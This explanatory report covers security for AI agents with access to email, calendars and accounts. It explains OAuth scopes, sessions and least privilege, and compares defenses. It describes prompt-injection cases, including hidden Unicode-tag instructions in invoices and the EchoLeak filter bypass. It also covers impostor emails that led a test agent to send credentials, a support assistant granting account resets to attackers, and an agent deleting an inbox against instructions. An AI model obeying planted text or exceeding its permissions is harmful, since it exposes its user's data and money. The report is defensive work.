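# Security controls for AI agents with delegated access to email and other accounts

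## How an agent gets access to an account

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. People now connect agents to their email, calendars, files and shopping accounts so that the agent can answer a meeting request or pay a bill while they do something else. This gives the agent delegated access, which is permission to act in an account that someone else owns.

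An attacker may steal the password or token that opens an account, or may mislead the agent that already holds it. Controls that prevent theft often do nothing to keep the agent from being misled. The reason lies in how an agent works and what it holds once someone has connected it to a mailbox.

Agents of this kind are already common. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up Muse, Meta's personal agent, in the six weeks after its release on September 8, 2026, and a quarter of them use it daily (Osmonbekov, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, 2026). On December 2, OpenAI extended access to its rival agents, called Dots, from subscribers paying $100 a month to those paying $20 (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026).

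### The agent loop

Suppose a freelance designer, Maya, has an agent that reads her mail, answers meeting requests, files invoices and can pay by card. On Friday she tells it to file the week's invoices. The software around the model assembles one long text containing the developer's standing instructions, Maya's request and a description of each available tool, such as searching the mailbox or saving a file. The model reads this and produces more text, which is sometimes a tool call, a short structured request that names a tool and its inputs. For example, a call might name the mail search tool and give the word "invoice" and the last seven days as inputs. The software then runs the search at the mail service and adds the result to the text. The model reads the longer text and proposes the next call, perhaps to open the first of three messages. This repeats until the model produces an ordinary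 answer for Maya or the software reaches a limit on the number of steps.

The model can reach the mailbox only by writing requests, which the surrounding software either carries out or rejects. Security checks placed in that software work even when the model misbehaves. In a well-built agent, the software also attaches the credential to each request, so the credential never appears in the text that the model reads.

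An agent's tools vary by product. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* lists a visual browser, a simpler text browser, a terminal for running commands, direct access to other programs' interfaces, and connectors to apps such as Gmail.

The loop can start without Maya present. For example, OpenAI's *Google app for ChatGPT data controls FAQ* explains that a user can set up a task in ChatGPT that runs when a connected Gmail account receives a new message, with conditions on the sender or subject line. Anyone whose message meets the conditions can then start the agent, and that message becomes part of what the agent reads.

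### An access token from a consent screen

Apps once needed a user's email password to read their mail. The password gave an app full access to the account, and the user could revoke that access only by changing the password. OAuth, the standard behind most "connect your account" buttons, replaced this arrangement. *OAuth 2.0* (Hardt, 2012) defines the version in wide use.

In a draft of the OAuth standard, Hammer gives the example of a printing service that needs a customer's photos from a photo-sharing site. The customer signs in at a server that the photo site trusts, and that server issues the printing service its own credential, called an access token. This is a string that lets software act in an account without the password, so the printing service never learns it. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework*, a draft from the IETF, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards,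 describes the token as representing specific attributes of the access, such as its scope and lifetime. A scope is a named set of operations that the token permits, such as reading mail but not sending it.

When Maya connects her mailbox, the exchange usually runs like this:

1. Maya presses "connect" in the agent's app. The app sends her browser to the mail provider's authorization server, along with the app's identifier, the scopes it requests and an address to return to.
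2. She signs in on the provider's own page, with her second factor if she uses one. The app receives none of this.
3. The provider shows a consent screen that names the app and lists what it is asking for. Maya approves or declines.
4. If she approves, the provider sends her browser back to the app with a one-time code that expires quickly.
5. The app sends the code directly to the authorization server, with proof that it is the same app that began the exchange. It gets back an access token and, in most cases, a refresh token.
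6. From then on the app attaches the access token to each request. The mail service checks that the token is still valid and that its scope covers the operation, and refuses the request otherwise.

Steps 4 and 5 use a code instead of sending the access token through the browser, because anything that passes through a browser can end up in its history or in a log. A thief could use a leaked access token immediately, but a leaked code is of little use because the thief lacks the proof that must be sent with it.

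Access tokens are usually short-lived, often lasting about an hour. When one expires, the app sends the refresh token to the authorization server and receives a new access token, without Maya seeing anything. Pressing "allow" once can therefore give an agent access for months. That access ends when she disconnects the app or revokes its permission at the mail provider, or when the refresh token expires under the provider's rules.

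Revoking an agent's access does not erase the information it has already obtained. Disconnecting Gmail from ChatGPT stops the related monitoring of the mailbox, but OpenAI notes that existing chats and saved memories stay until the user deletes them.

Scopes give this route a precision that passwords lack, up to a point. A scope describes operations and has nothing to say about purposes. If Maya's token permits sending mail, it permits sending any text to any address, and the mail service has no way to tell a reply that she wanted from one she would have been horrified by. (Which scopes to grant is a question for later.)

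An agent's own settings are separate from the permissions its access token carries, though people easily confuse the two. ChatGPT requests the Google scopes that its enabled actions need, and in a workplace account an administrator can either switch off an action in ChatGPT or withhold the scope at Google. If the token already carries permission to edit files, switching off the editing action stops ChatGPT from attempting edits, but anyone else who obtained the token could still use it to make them. Withholding the scope removes the permission from the token itself. Consent can also cover more than the user intended. With workplace Microsoft accounts, a single permission request in ChatGPT may cover several apps, according to OpenAI's *Outlook email and calendar app for ChatGPT*.

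### A saved password

Many websites don't offer an OAuth connection. The print shop where Maya orders business cards has only a sign-in form, so her agent has to open the page in a browser and fill in the form, as a person would.

Pasting a password into the chat is a crude way to give an agent access, because it leaves a copy in the conversation, where the model reads it and where it may stay for a long time. Password managers now offer a better way. According to 1Password's description of its own product (2026), an agent that reaches a sign-in form uses a unique digital key to prove its identity to 1Password. The user sees which login the agent needs and why, and approves or refuses on their own device. If the user approves, 1Password fills the password straight into the form, and the agent never receives it.

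ChatGPT dots can sign in with a connected 1Password vault, ChatGPT's own password manager or the one on the user's phone, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's help pages. These methods don't protect a password that the user types into the conversation or leaves in a document.

Keeping the password from the model is useful because no one can trick the model into revealing a password it has never read. But the approval covers only the sign-in. After that, the agent can do whatever the website lets a signed-in customer do. Aashish Tripathi, 1Password's chief product officer, says that an agent should do its job without permanent access to everything behind the account. How close a sign-in comes to that depends on what happens afterward, which the password manager has little control over.

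### A signed-in browser session

After a user signs in, a website gives the browser a cookie so that the user doesn't have to enter a password on every click. The cookie is a small piece of data that the browser sends back with each later request, and the site treats any request that carries it as coming from the account's owner. The period during which the site accepts the cookie is called a session.

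An agent can get a signed-in session without a password manager. With ChatGPT agent, the user can take over the agent's browser, sign in manually and hand back control. The agent may also use a browser where the user is already signed in. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* mentions an extension that can use an existing signed-in session in Chrome. Using the user's own browser is convenient, but it can expose more than the user intended because a browser in daily use tends to hold active sessions for dozens of sites.

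A session has no scopes, so the agent can do nearly anything the owner could do by clicking. On the print shop's site, that means placing orders, reading past ones and changing the delivery address. Some sites require the password again before a sensitive change, which blocks an agent that has no way to provide it. The agent's maker can also set limits. Xcelcor reports that OpenAI requires a Dots user to take over for the most sensitive actions, such as changing a password or transferring money. Such limits restrict the agent but don't change what the login cookie allows. Notebookcheck points out that a login cookie is enough to enter an account without the password or the second factor.

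The website sets how long a session lasts. A bank may end it after a few idle minutes, while a shop may keep it open for months. Dots stay signed in until the session expires, so the user approves a login once rather than at each visit. The user can end the session sooner by clearing the site's cookies from the agent's browser. Closing the chat doesn't end it, and signing out on the user's own laptop usually doesn't either, because the agent's browser holds a separate session on another machine.

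Makers also change what their agents may do with a login, sometimes quickly. At launch, ChatGPT's cloud browser, which runs on OpenAI's computers, did not accept credentials and stopped when a site required a sign-in, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. By December 2, 2026, Dots were signing in with saved passwords. A user who was comfortable with an arrangement at launch would have had reason to review it.

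### What Maya's agent can reach

Maya's agent uses all of these routes:

| Account | How the agent gets in | What its tools can do |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Access token | Search, read and send messages |
| Calendar | Access token | Read, create and change events |
| File storage | Access token | Read files and save new ones |
| Print shop's website | Password manager, which opens a session | Browse, fill in forms, place orders |
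| A client's project site | Session that Maya opened by signing in herself | Read pages, download files, post comments |
| Payment card | Card details stored with the agent's maker | Pay a merchant |

The agent also keeps a memory (notes it carries from one task to the next) and runs a scheduled task each morning to go through new mail. The card works much like the Wallet feature in ChatGPT, which completes purchases with the user's approval (Ortiz, *Dots opens up*, 2026). This set-up gives the agent broad access, which a busy person might grant by pressing "allow" six times in one afternoon.

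### Why the agent can mistake text for an order

Much of what passes through Maya's agent is untrusted content, meaning text or media that someone other than the user or the developer could have created. This includes all web pages, shared files, calendar invitations and incoming emails. A conventional mail program handles such content safely enough because it only displays it, but a language model reads it the same way it reads its instructions.

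The model receives the developer's rules, Maya's request and the body of a stranger's email as text in a single sequence, and the same computation runs over all of it. Developers put markers between the parts and train models to give the developer's and the user's words more authority than words that come back from a tool. This helps a lot, but training produces only a tendency, which unusual phrasing or a well-chosen context can overcome. Nothing inside the model enforces the distinction the way an operating system enforces a file permission.

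Databases once had a problem that looks similar, in which text typed into a web form could become part of a database command and change what it did. Programmers largely fixed this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database determines the command's structure before it processes any outside text. Language models have no dependable equivalent, and it isn't obvious what one would look like, since people use these models for their ability to interpret loose prose and act on it.

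Better markers alone would not solve a further problem, which is that Maya often wants her agent to act on instructions in her mail. If a client asks to move a meeting from Wednesday to Thursday and to send the latest draft to a colleague, a useful agent does both. An impostor's request can be worded the same way, so the agent can't tell from the text alone whether the writer has the standing to make that particular request.

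In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this weakness by placing instructions in content that the agent reads. The agent then follows them as if its user had given them. The attacker doesn't need access to Maya's account or the agent's software, only a way to get text to the model, such as an email address. According to OpenAI's help pages, which Xcelcor quotes, the defenses in Dots reduce the risk of an unwanted action but "do not eliminate it".

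Suppose an incoming invoice contains an instruction, in text too faint for a person to notice, for any AI system handling the file to send the month's other invoices to an outside address. If the model treats the instruction as part of its task, it proposes a tool call to send the email, and the software attaches Maya's access token. The mail service confirms that the token is valid and its scope includes sending, then delivers the message.

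## Credential theft, prompt injection and manipulation compared

The mail service in that example worked as designed, and its log entry for the message would look like the entry for any other message the agent had sent for Maya.

An account that an agent can use may be harmed in four ways. In credential theft, an attacker obtains a password, token or session and acts in the account directly. In prompt injection, an attacker disguises commands in material the agent reads, as with the faint text in the invoice. In manipulation, someone sends the agent a false but plausible request or story, with no disguised commands, and the agent goes along with it. For example, an impostor might write to Maya's agent as her accountant and ask for last year's invoices. The agent can also make a mistake without an attacker, such as sending one client's contract to another.

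| Harm | Who acts in the account | What the service's log shows | Does a password change end it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential theft | The thief, or the agent on the thief's orders | Maya's login or the agent's app, sometimes from an unfamiliar address | Yes for a stolen password, not reliably for a token or session |
| Prompt injection | Maya's agent | The agent's app, using its valid access | No |
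| Manipulation | Maya's agent | The agent's app, using its valid access | No |
| Agent's own mistake | Maya's agent | The agent's app, using its valid access | No |

Injection, manipulation and mistakes leave the same entry in the service's log, so Maya can tell them apart only if the agent's own record includes what it read before it acted. Muse gives its user a trail of what the agent did and plans to do, as Columbus reports in *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (2026). A list of actions helps, but it may not identify the email that prompted them. When the agent works in a signed-in browser, the website's log is even less informative because it attributes every click to Maya.

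Some services cancel the tokens they have issued to apps when a user changes their password. On those services, changing the password disconnects Maya's agent, which interrupts an injection until she reconnects it. The planted email will still be in her inbox then, so the agent can read it again.

### A stolen token in Muse's Mac app

On September 21, 2026, Patrick Wardle, a Mac security researcher who once worked at the NSA, published a demonstration of how to take over Muse on a Mac. The app had an undocumented setting that determined where it sent dictated speech for transcription, and any program running under the user's login could change it without further permission from macOS. The next time the user dictated, the app would send the attacker's program the audio and the token that signs in to the Muse account.

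According to The Hacker News' *One Hidden Meta Muse Setting Could Let Attackers Turn the AI Assistant* (2026), Wardle could read what the user dictated, add instructions that Muse treated as the user's own, and use the captured token to read past chats and command the agent directly. Because one Muse account can be active on several devices, the token also gave him access beyond the Mac. He used it to make the app on an iPhone report its exact location, scan for nearby Bluetooth devices and list the smart-home commands it could send. In these tests, the agent drafted messages but did not send them on its own.

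Wardle never obtained a mail password or mail token. Meta stores the credentials for connected services apart from the agent, and a separate process called Sentinel attaches the real credential only as a request leaves Meta's system. Columbus notes that the attack did not defeat this protection. But a thief who commands the agent can use the connected accounts without holding their credentials. The separation helps once Meta cancels the Muse token, because the thief has no mail token to fall back on.

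Arntz explains in *Meta’s Muse AI assistant has a zero-day* (2026) that ordinary data-stealing malware has to find passwords, documents and chat histories one by one, while a hijacked agent gives access to them through a single login. Wardle warned that security software may not react, because the commands come from a legitimate signed app. A mail provider would be in a similar position, because the requests would come from Muse with the credential the provider had issued for it.

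How serious the flaw was depends on how hard it is to run a program on someone else's Mac. David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs stressed that the flaw was local, so an attacker couldn't use it remotely against a clean machine, and Meta removed the setting within a day. Wardle agreed that an attacker first had to run code on the Mac, but pointed out that they could do so by persuading the user to paste in a single command. In November, researchers reported a chain of Muse flaws that could expose a user's private chats, starting from one malicious web page instead of malware (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats*).

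If a thief stole the equivalent token for Maya's agent, changing her mailbox password would probably not help, because the token belongs to her account with the agent's maker. She would have to remove the malware, so that it couldn't capture the replacement token, and then end her sessions on that account. Thieves can also steal tokens from a company that holds them for many customers, as they did from Salesloft's Drift chatbot in 2025. Cleaning the user's computer does not help in that case.

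### Hidden instructions in an invoice

Researchers demonstrated prompt injection through email before criminals used it. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's mail and files. The attacker only had to send an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the recipient later asked Copilot about a related subject, it retrieved the email along with internal documents, followed the instructions and put confidential text in the web address of an image. The recipient's browser requested the image automatically, without the recipient clicking anything, and this sent the text to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it knew of no affected customers.

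By mid-2026 criminals were sending prompt injections in real email. Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, reported that almost all the injections their company, Sublime Security, had seen were meant to make AI security tools classify a malicious email as harmless. Such an attack gets the email into the inbox but doesn't make an agent do anything there.

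On October 22, 2026, Sublime Security observed an invoice fraud campaign that also used prompt injection to target AI agents that can take actions. The company's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* lists its report on the campaign, *Invoice fraud campaign adds prompt injection aimed at email AI agents*, under October 26. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes the invoice fraud, which was ordinary. The emails went mostly to financial controllers and carried invoices for about $88,000 that appeared to come from a cybersecurity company. The sender posed as a founder or chief executive of the recipient's own firm, included an invented earlier exchange and offered a 10% discount that would soon expire.

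The emails also contained a hidden instruction for any agent handling the message to forward it, with its PDF, to an address at the target's company that looked like part of the accounts-payable process. The attacker hid the text from human readers by formatting it to be invisible and writing it in Unicode tag characters, which mail programs don't display but some models can decode.

The agent only had to perform a routine step to get the invoice from a colleague's mailbox to the people who pay invoices. It did not have to pay anyone or send confidential data out of the company, so the request was modest for such an attack. A rule blocking mail to outside addresses would not have stopped it. If Maya's agent followed a similar request, it might save a false invoice in the folder of bills she pays on Fridays, and she would then pay it herself.

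Sublime tried the hidden text on several models. Some didn't mention it, some repeated it in their summaries, and some flagged it as an attack and advised reporting the message. The campaign is good evidence of what attackers now attempt, but Sublime found it by scanning mail, which doesn't show how often agents follow such instructions. Losses do occur through other routes. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated summary of research by the security company Zscaler, describes two campaigns in which hidden instructions on websites led agents to make payments.

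Some phishing emails are written to deceive both the human recipient and the AI assistant, as the security company Barracuda found (Mascellino, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, 2026). Concealment alone doesn't reveal an email's purpose. Microsoft (2026) described a large phishing campaign that used the same invisible characters only to break up words such as "funding", so that conventional filters would miss them. There is good reason for a filter to quarantine any message containing such characters, whichever reader the attacker was targeting.

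### A believable email from a colleague

Manipulation requires neither malware nor hidden text. In *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026), researchers at the data-security company Varonis tried four familiar kinds of phishing on an email agent they had built on OpenClaw, an open-source platform for running agents. The agent, named Pinchy, monitored a Gmail inbox containing invented but realistic cloud keys, customer records, calendar invitations and conversations between colleagues.

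Each scenario ran under two sets of standing instructions. The generic set covered ordinary office work, while the strict set warned of phishing and similar scams, according to TechRadar's *OpenClaw AI agent tricked into phishing attacks, with user data compromised*. The strict set also told the agent to verify who was asking before acting on a sensitive request.

| Scenario | Generic instructions | Strict instructions |
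|---|---|---|
| "Dan", a team lead, asks for system access during a supposed emergency | Sent cloud keys, database details and server logins to an outside Gmail address | Failed in the same way |
| A colleague working from home asks for this week's customer export | Sent the records of 247 business customers | Failed in the same way |
| A holiday email offers a $100 gift card through a link | Opened the page and entered made-up details, then recognized the fraud | Blocked it at once |
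| A fake timesheet app asks for access through Google's real consent screen | Investigated the app and stopped before consenting | Stopped before consenting |

Varonis gave the agent only partial credit for the timesheet test because it had visited the suspicious site to investigate. The agent did investigate skilfully. It extracted the address where Google would send the user after consent, examined it separately, as few people do, and concluded that the site was suspicious. Yet the same agent sent database credentials to a stranger who had signed an email with a colleague's first name.

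Varonis tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and described how they differed, but didn't give scores for each model. GPT-5.4 was less likely to enter data on outside sites without confirmation, while Gemini 3.1 Pro interacted more before treating an attack as suspicious. Varonis found both consistently vulnerable to attackers plausibly posing as a colleague.

Varonis attributes the failure with "Dan" to urgency, and says the agent wrote in its reasoning afterward that it had broken the verification rule. But a model's later account of its own error is weak evidence of the cause, and the customer export went out on a casual request with no emergency. In both failures, nothing forced a check of the sender. "Dan" wrote from an outside Gmail account, while the real Dan had a company address. Software could have compared the two addresses without judging the tone of the message.

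Adding a section on email safety to the agent's instructions reduced the number of successful attacks in Varonis's tests, mainly in the lower-stakes scenarios, but did not fully prevent the agent from giving away credentials. Four scenarios are too few to estimate an attack success rate (the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal), and Varonis sells products for this problem. The tests do show that a clear instruction to verify identity can fail to prevent an attack.

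Maya's agent is vulnerable to the same approach. Most weeks, she receives an email from "Tom at the studio" asking for the latest draft. If an impersonator sends one and the agent answers it, the log will contain a normal reply. Changing her password won't help because the impersonator never needed it.

### Meta's support agent and the Instagram takeovers

In spring 2026, attackers targeted people's accounts through plain requests to Meta's AI support assistant, which none of the victims had connected to anything. Meta had announced in March that the assistant would be able to reset passwords on Facebook and Instagram, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. An attacker opened a chat with the assistant, named the target account and asked to link a new email address to it.

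Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video circulated on Telegram in which the attacker connects from an internet address near the target's usual location and then makes the request. The assistant sent a one-time code to the new email address, which let the attacker reset the password. Attackers seized accounts belonging to the Obama White House and the cosmetics retailer Sephora, among others, as well as accounts with short names that resell for large sums.

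The attacker gained access through the support process by falsely claiming ownership, without first stealing a credential. Meta describes the cause more narrowly. Its notice to the attorney general of Maine, quoted in SecurityWeek's *Meta says 20000 Instagram accounts hacked via AI tool abuse*, said the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended". Meta blamed a bug in separate code, which failed to check that the address in the request matched the one on the account and so sent reset links to strangers.

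The attackers' account and Meta's are reasonably consistent. The request succeeded because no code outside the conversation compared the two addresses. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, likened the assistant to human support staff, whom callers have long talked into opening other people's accounts. A code check that refuses any address not already on file would block such a request even if the caller had persuaded the person or model handling it.

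Meta counted 20,225 potentially affected accounts, though the true number may be lower because the rightful owners could have requested some of the resets. The takeovers began around April 17, and Meta discovered them on May 31. The company then disabled the assistant and removed the code that let it reset accounts, according to this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*. It also canceled the reset links, reset the passwords again and put the affected accounts through a security check.

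These takeovers began with manipulation of the support assistant and ended in credential theft. After the reset, the attacker had a working password and signed in as the owner would, so login controls could help again. The attackers said the method failed against accounts with two-factor login, and Krebs on Security wrote that even a code sent by text message would probably have blocked it. Changing the password alone did not fix the problem while the assistant would grant another reset to anyone who asked.

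If Maya has an Instagram account for her portfolio, her own agent's settings don't affect this risk, because an attacker would mislead Meta's support agent instead. Her protection is two-factor login on the account and whatever checks Meta has built around that agent.

### An agent that deleted an inbox

Agents also do damage when nobody is trying to mislead them. Summer Yue, a safety and alignment director at Meta Superintelligence, wrote in early 2026 that an OpenClaw agent had deleted her entire inbox, although she had told it to confirm with her before acting (Intelligibberish, *AI Security Roundup*, 2026).

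One person's post is little evidence of how often this happens, but it illustrates why a safeguard belongs in the software around the model rather than in an instruction to ask first. A limit on bulk deletion and a way to restore deleted mail would have been useful for Yue's mailbox. Defenses against intruders and suspicious messages would not have helped, because neither was involved.

### Where injection shades into manipulation

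The invisible text in Sublime's invoices was clearly injection, a command that the sender hid from people and aimed at software. The request for a customer export was clearly manipulation, since any human colleague could have read the lie and believed it. Many emails are partly both. Varonis concedes that even a simple request to send credentials carries an implicit instruction, and its own tests include such cases.

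An email that says "please forward this invoice to accounts" is prompt injection if the sender hides the sentence in white text, manipulation if the sentence is visible but signed with a false name, and a legitimate request if it comes from the user's real bookkeeper. The agent takes the same action in all three cases.

EchoLeak exploited this overlap. Microsoft had a filter for injected commands, but Aim Security's researchers got past it by wording their instructions as if for the human recipient, without mentioning Copilot or AI, so the message resembled a normal email. The text still worked as an injection because Copilot followed it while doing a different task for the user.

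Filters for hidden commands look for features of the text such as invisible characters, tiny or white lettering, phrases addressed to an AI system, and attempts to cancel earlier instructions. An honest email rarely has any of these, so a match is evidence of an attack. An impostor's request for a design draft has none of them either, because the only thing wrong with it is the sender's identity, which the text doesn't reveal. Detecting the impostor requires comparing the sender's address with earlier mail, looking the person up in a directory, or telephoning them.

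A stricter filter can hold far more genuine requests than false ones when false ones are rare. Suppose Maya receives 40 genuine requests a week to send or forward something, and one false request a month. A filter that caught 90% of the false requests and wrongly held only 5% of the genuine ones would be remarkably good, but it would still hold about eight genuine requests a month and at most one false one. Maya would soon be releasing everything it held without reading it.

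Varonis distinguishes prompt injection from manipulation by the defense each requires. Defenders counter injection by controlling how outside text enters the model, and manipulation by verifying who is asking before any sensitive action runs. The distinction is useful, but Maya doesn't have to classify an email correctly to be safe from it. Checking where a message is going before it is sent applies equally to hidden text, a convincing lie and an honest mistake.

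### Which controls stop which harm

Three of the controls in the table below act on what the agent does. An action gate is code outside the model that allows, holds or blocks each action before it takes effect. A confirmation step holds an action at the gate until a person approves it. A settings alert tells the owner about a persistent change, one that stays in effect after the session ends, such as a new forwarding rule or an injected instruction saved in the agent's memory. The alert should be sent out-of-band, through a channel the agent can't read or write to. If it goes to Maya's inbox, a misled agent could archive it before she sees it.

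An action gate helps against a thief only if the thief has to pass through it. Someone who steals the mail token can use it directly with the mail service, bypassing the gate in the agent's software. Someone who steals the token that controls the agent, as in Wardle's attack, does have to pass through the gate. But if the agent asks for approval in its own chat window, the thief can approve the request. The request therefore has to reach Maya on a separate device or channel that the stolen token doesn't give access to.

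Token rotation here means replacing a token and canceling the old one. The entries assume that Maya's agent is already connected and signed in.

| Control | Stolen credential | Injected instruction | Plausible false request | Agent's own mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password change | **Partly.** Shuts out a thief who has the password; a stolen token may keep working. | **No.** The attacker never used the password. | **No.** The impostor never used it either. | **No.** There is no intruder to shut out. |
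| Two-factor login | **Partly.** Stops a stolen password; a token or cookie comes from a login already completed. | **No.** The agent is past the login. | **Rarely.** Helps only if the deception leads to a new login, as on Instagram. | **No.** The agent has permission to be there. |
| Login alert | **Partly.** Reveals a new sign-in; using a stolen token may involve none. | **No.** No new sign-in occurs. | **Rarely.** Reveals a takeover only if the impostor then signs in. | **No.** No new sign-in occurs. |
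| Token rotation | **Yes, for a stolen token.** The old one stops working, though malware could capture the new one. | **No.** The agent receives the new token and reads the same email. | **No.** The agent can answer the impostor with the new token. | **No.** The new token permits the same error. |
| Content filter | **No.** A thief can act without sending the agent any message. | **Partly.** Catches hidden text and known phrasing; careful wording gets through. | **Rarely.** The text resembles normal business. | **No.** There may be no hostile text to find. |
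| Action gate | **Partly.** Restrains a thief who works through the agent, not one who uses the mail token directly. | **Yes, where a rule covers the action.** The rule applies whatever the agent has read. | **Yes, where a rule covers the action.** A new recipient can trigger it; a routine-looking step may pass. | **Yes, where a rule covers the action.** A limit on bulk deletion is one example. |
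| Confirmation step | **Partly.** Works if the thief must go through the agent and can't give the approval. | **Mostly.** Maya can refuse an action she never requested, if she sees its real details. | **Partly.** The story that convinced the agent may convince her too. | **Mostly.** She knows what she wanted, provided she reads the request. |
| Settings alert | **Partly.** Reveals a forwarding rule the thief adds, not the mail the thief reads. | **Partly.** Reveals a lasting change, not a single forwarded email. | **Partly.** Reveals a delegate added for an impostor, not a file already sent. | **Partly.** Reveals a setting changed in error, not deleted mail. |

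## Choosing what to connect and which permissions to grant

All the controls in that comparison act on an agent that is already connected. Maya can limit the damage with less effort before she connects the agent, because no one can exploit a permission it never received, whether through theft or a misleading email. Security engineers call this least privilege, which means giving each program only the access its task requires. The potential damage from a failure grows directly with the permissions a user has granted, according to *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers.

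Governments have given organizations stricter advice. On May 1, 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes countries (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) published joint guidance on adopting agents. They recommend that organizations never give an agent broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems and use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, according to *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026). CISA (2026), one of the two US agencies, says the risks include privilege escalation, in which a program ends up with more permission than anyone intended.

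The agencies were writing for high-impact systems that support governments and critical infrastructure, as Forrester's *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS* points out. Taken literally, their advice would rule out an email agent for Maya, since a freelancer's inbox is full of contracts and bank letters. She can still follow it when deciding which accounts to connect first. For Dots, Xcelcor similarly suggests starting with a site where a mistake would do little harm and leaving the bank for later.

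### From a list of tasks to a list of permissions

Maya starts by writing down the specific tasks she wants done. "Save invoices from this week's mail in one folder" justifies very few permissions, unlike "handle my email," which could justify any. For each task, she notes what the agent must read and change, picks the narrowest permission that allows this, and decides when the permission should end.

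| Task | What the agent needs | What Maya withholds | When access ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize new mail each morning | Reading mail | Sending, deleting, changing settings | Review every three months |
| Answer meeting requests | Reading mail, seeing when she is free, drafting replies | Sending without her approval | Review every three months |
| File invoices | Reading mail, saving new files | Her existing files | Review every three months |
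| Order business cards | A session at the print shop and one card payment | A session that stays open | When she has placed the order |
| Download files from a client's project site | A session on that site | Posting comments | When the project ends |

The exercise reveals permissions that no task uses. For example, her agent can post comments on the client's site only because the tool that downloads files includes that function. She should switch off these unused functions in the agent's settings and withhold the matching scope where the provider allows it, because the agent's settings don't restrict a stolen token.

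Tools from outside companies need closer review. Whatever a tool returns is added to the text the model reads, so a compromised tool can inject instructions as well as run malicious code. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some developers direct users to a directory of vetted tools. An unlisted tool can run in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, before it gets access to real data.

Consent screens rarely offer an end date, and the refresh token keeps renewing the access, so Maya puts a reminder in her calendar and revokes the permission herself on the provider's page. The Forum describes a more ambitious approach called adaptive least privilege, in which software grants each permission when a task needs it and revokes it immediately afterward. This works well for the business cards but poorly for the morning summary, which would need a new grant every day. The Forum concedes that recurring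 tasks are a main benefit of agents.

Ending access also doesn't erase the agent's memory. Users of Dots currently can't view or delete individual memories, according to OpenAI's help pages as quoted by Xcelcor. That is a reason to decide what an agent may read before granting it access.

### Gmail and Outlook scopes

Google and Microsoft each publish a list of the scopes that an app can request. Microsoft's belong to Microsoft Graph, the interface through which apps reach Outlook mail and calendars. The ones that matter most for an email agent are these:

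| Operation | Gmail | Microsoft Graph |
|---|---|---|
| See senders, dates and subjects only | `gmail.metadata` | `Mail.ReadBasic` |
| Read whole messages | `gmail.readonly` | `Mail.Read` |
| Write drafts | `gmail.compose`, which also permits sending | `Mail.ReadWrite`, which also permits reading, editing and deleting mail |
| Send | `gmail.send` | `Mail.Send` |
| Sort and label mail | `gmail.modify`, which also permits reading and sending | `Mail.ReadWrite` |
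| Change settings | `gmail.settings.basic` for filters and automatic replies; `gmail.settings.sharing` for forwarding and delegates | `MailboxSettings.ReadWrite`, which includes rules that forward mail |

Suppose Maya wants the agent to draft replies that she will send herself. Gmail has no scope that permits drafting without sending, so if she grants `gmail.compose`, only the agent's software prevents it from sending what it writes. On Outlook, she can grant `Mail.ReadWrite` and withhold `Mail.Send`, and Microsoft will refuse any attempt to send. But `Mail.ReadWrite` also lets the agent delete or alter any message in her mailbox, which `gmail.compose` does not.

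The reading scopes are also too broad. Both cover every message in the mailbox, regardless of age or sender, even when a task needs only a few messages, such as this week's invoices. The metadata scopes hide the body of each message, so an agent can use them to sort mail by sender but not to file an invoice.

Permission to change settings deserves the most suspicion because hardly any daily task requires it. An agent that turns on Maya's holiday reply in Gmail needs `gmail.settings.basic`, but the same scope would let it create a filter that sends her bank's warnings to the trash. Microsoft's `MailboxSettings.ReadWrite` doesn't permit sending, but an agent can use it to create a rule that forwards mail out of the account. Google reserves `gmail.settings.sharing` for workplace accounts whose administrator has authorized the app. This protects Maya's personal account from an agent that uses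 a token, but an agent operating her signed-in browser could still make changes through the settings page.

Some file storage and calendar scopes are narrower. Google's `drive.file` limits an app to files that it created or that the user opened with it, which is nearly ideal for saving invoices. A free/busy calendar scope shows when Maya is busy but not whom she is with.

Maya may not get to choose among these, because the agent's maker decides which scopes to request. Google's consent screen often shows a separate checkbox for each scope, and she can leave one empty and see whether the task still works. Products also add their own controls. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) says that users choose which apps to connect and define what a dot may do on its own. If a product requires permission to send mail before it will read any, Maya has to accept that,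 choose another product, or give the agent its own mailbox.

### The Rule of Two

Permissions that are reasonable separately can be dangerous in combination. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on October 31 of that year, offers developers a way to check for this. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta argues, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

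- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change state (alter something outside the conversation, such as a file or an order) or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three in one session, without clearing its context, should not work autonomously. It needs a person's approval or another reliable check.

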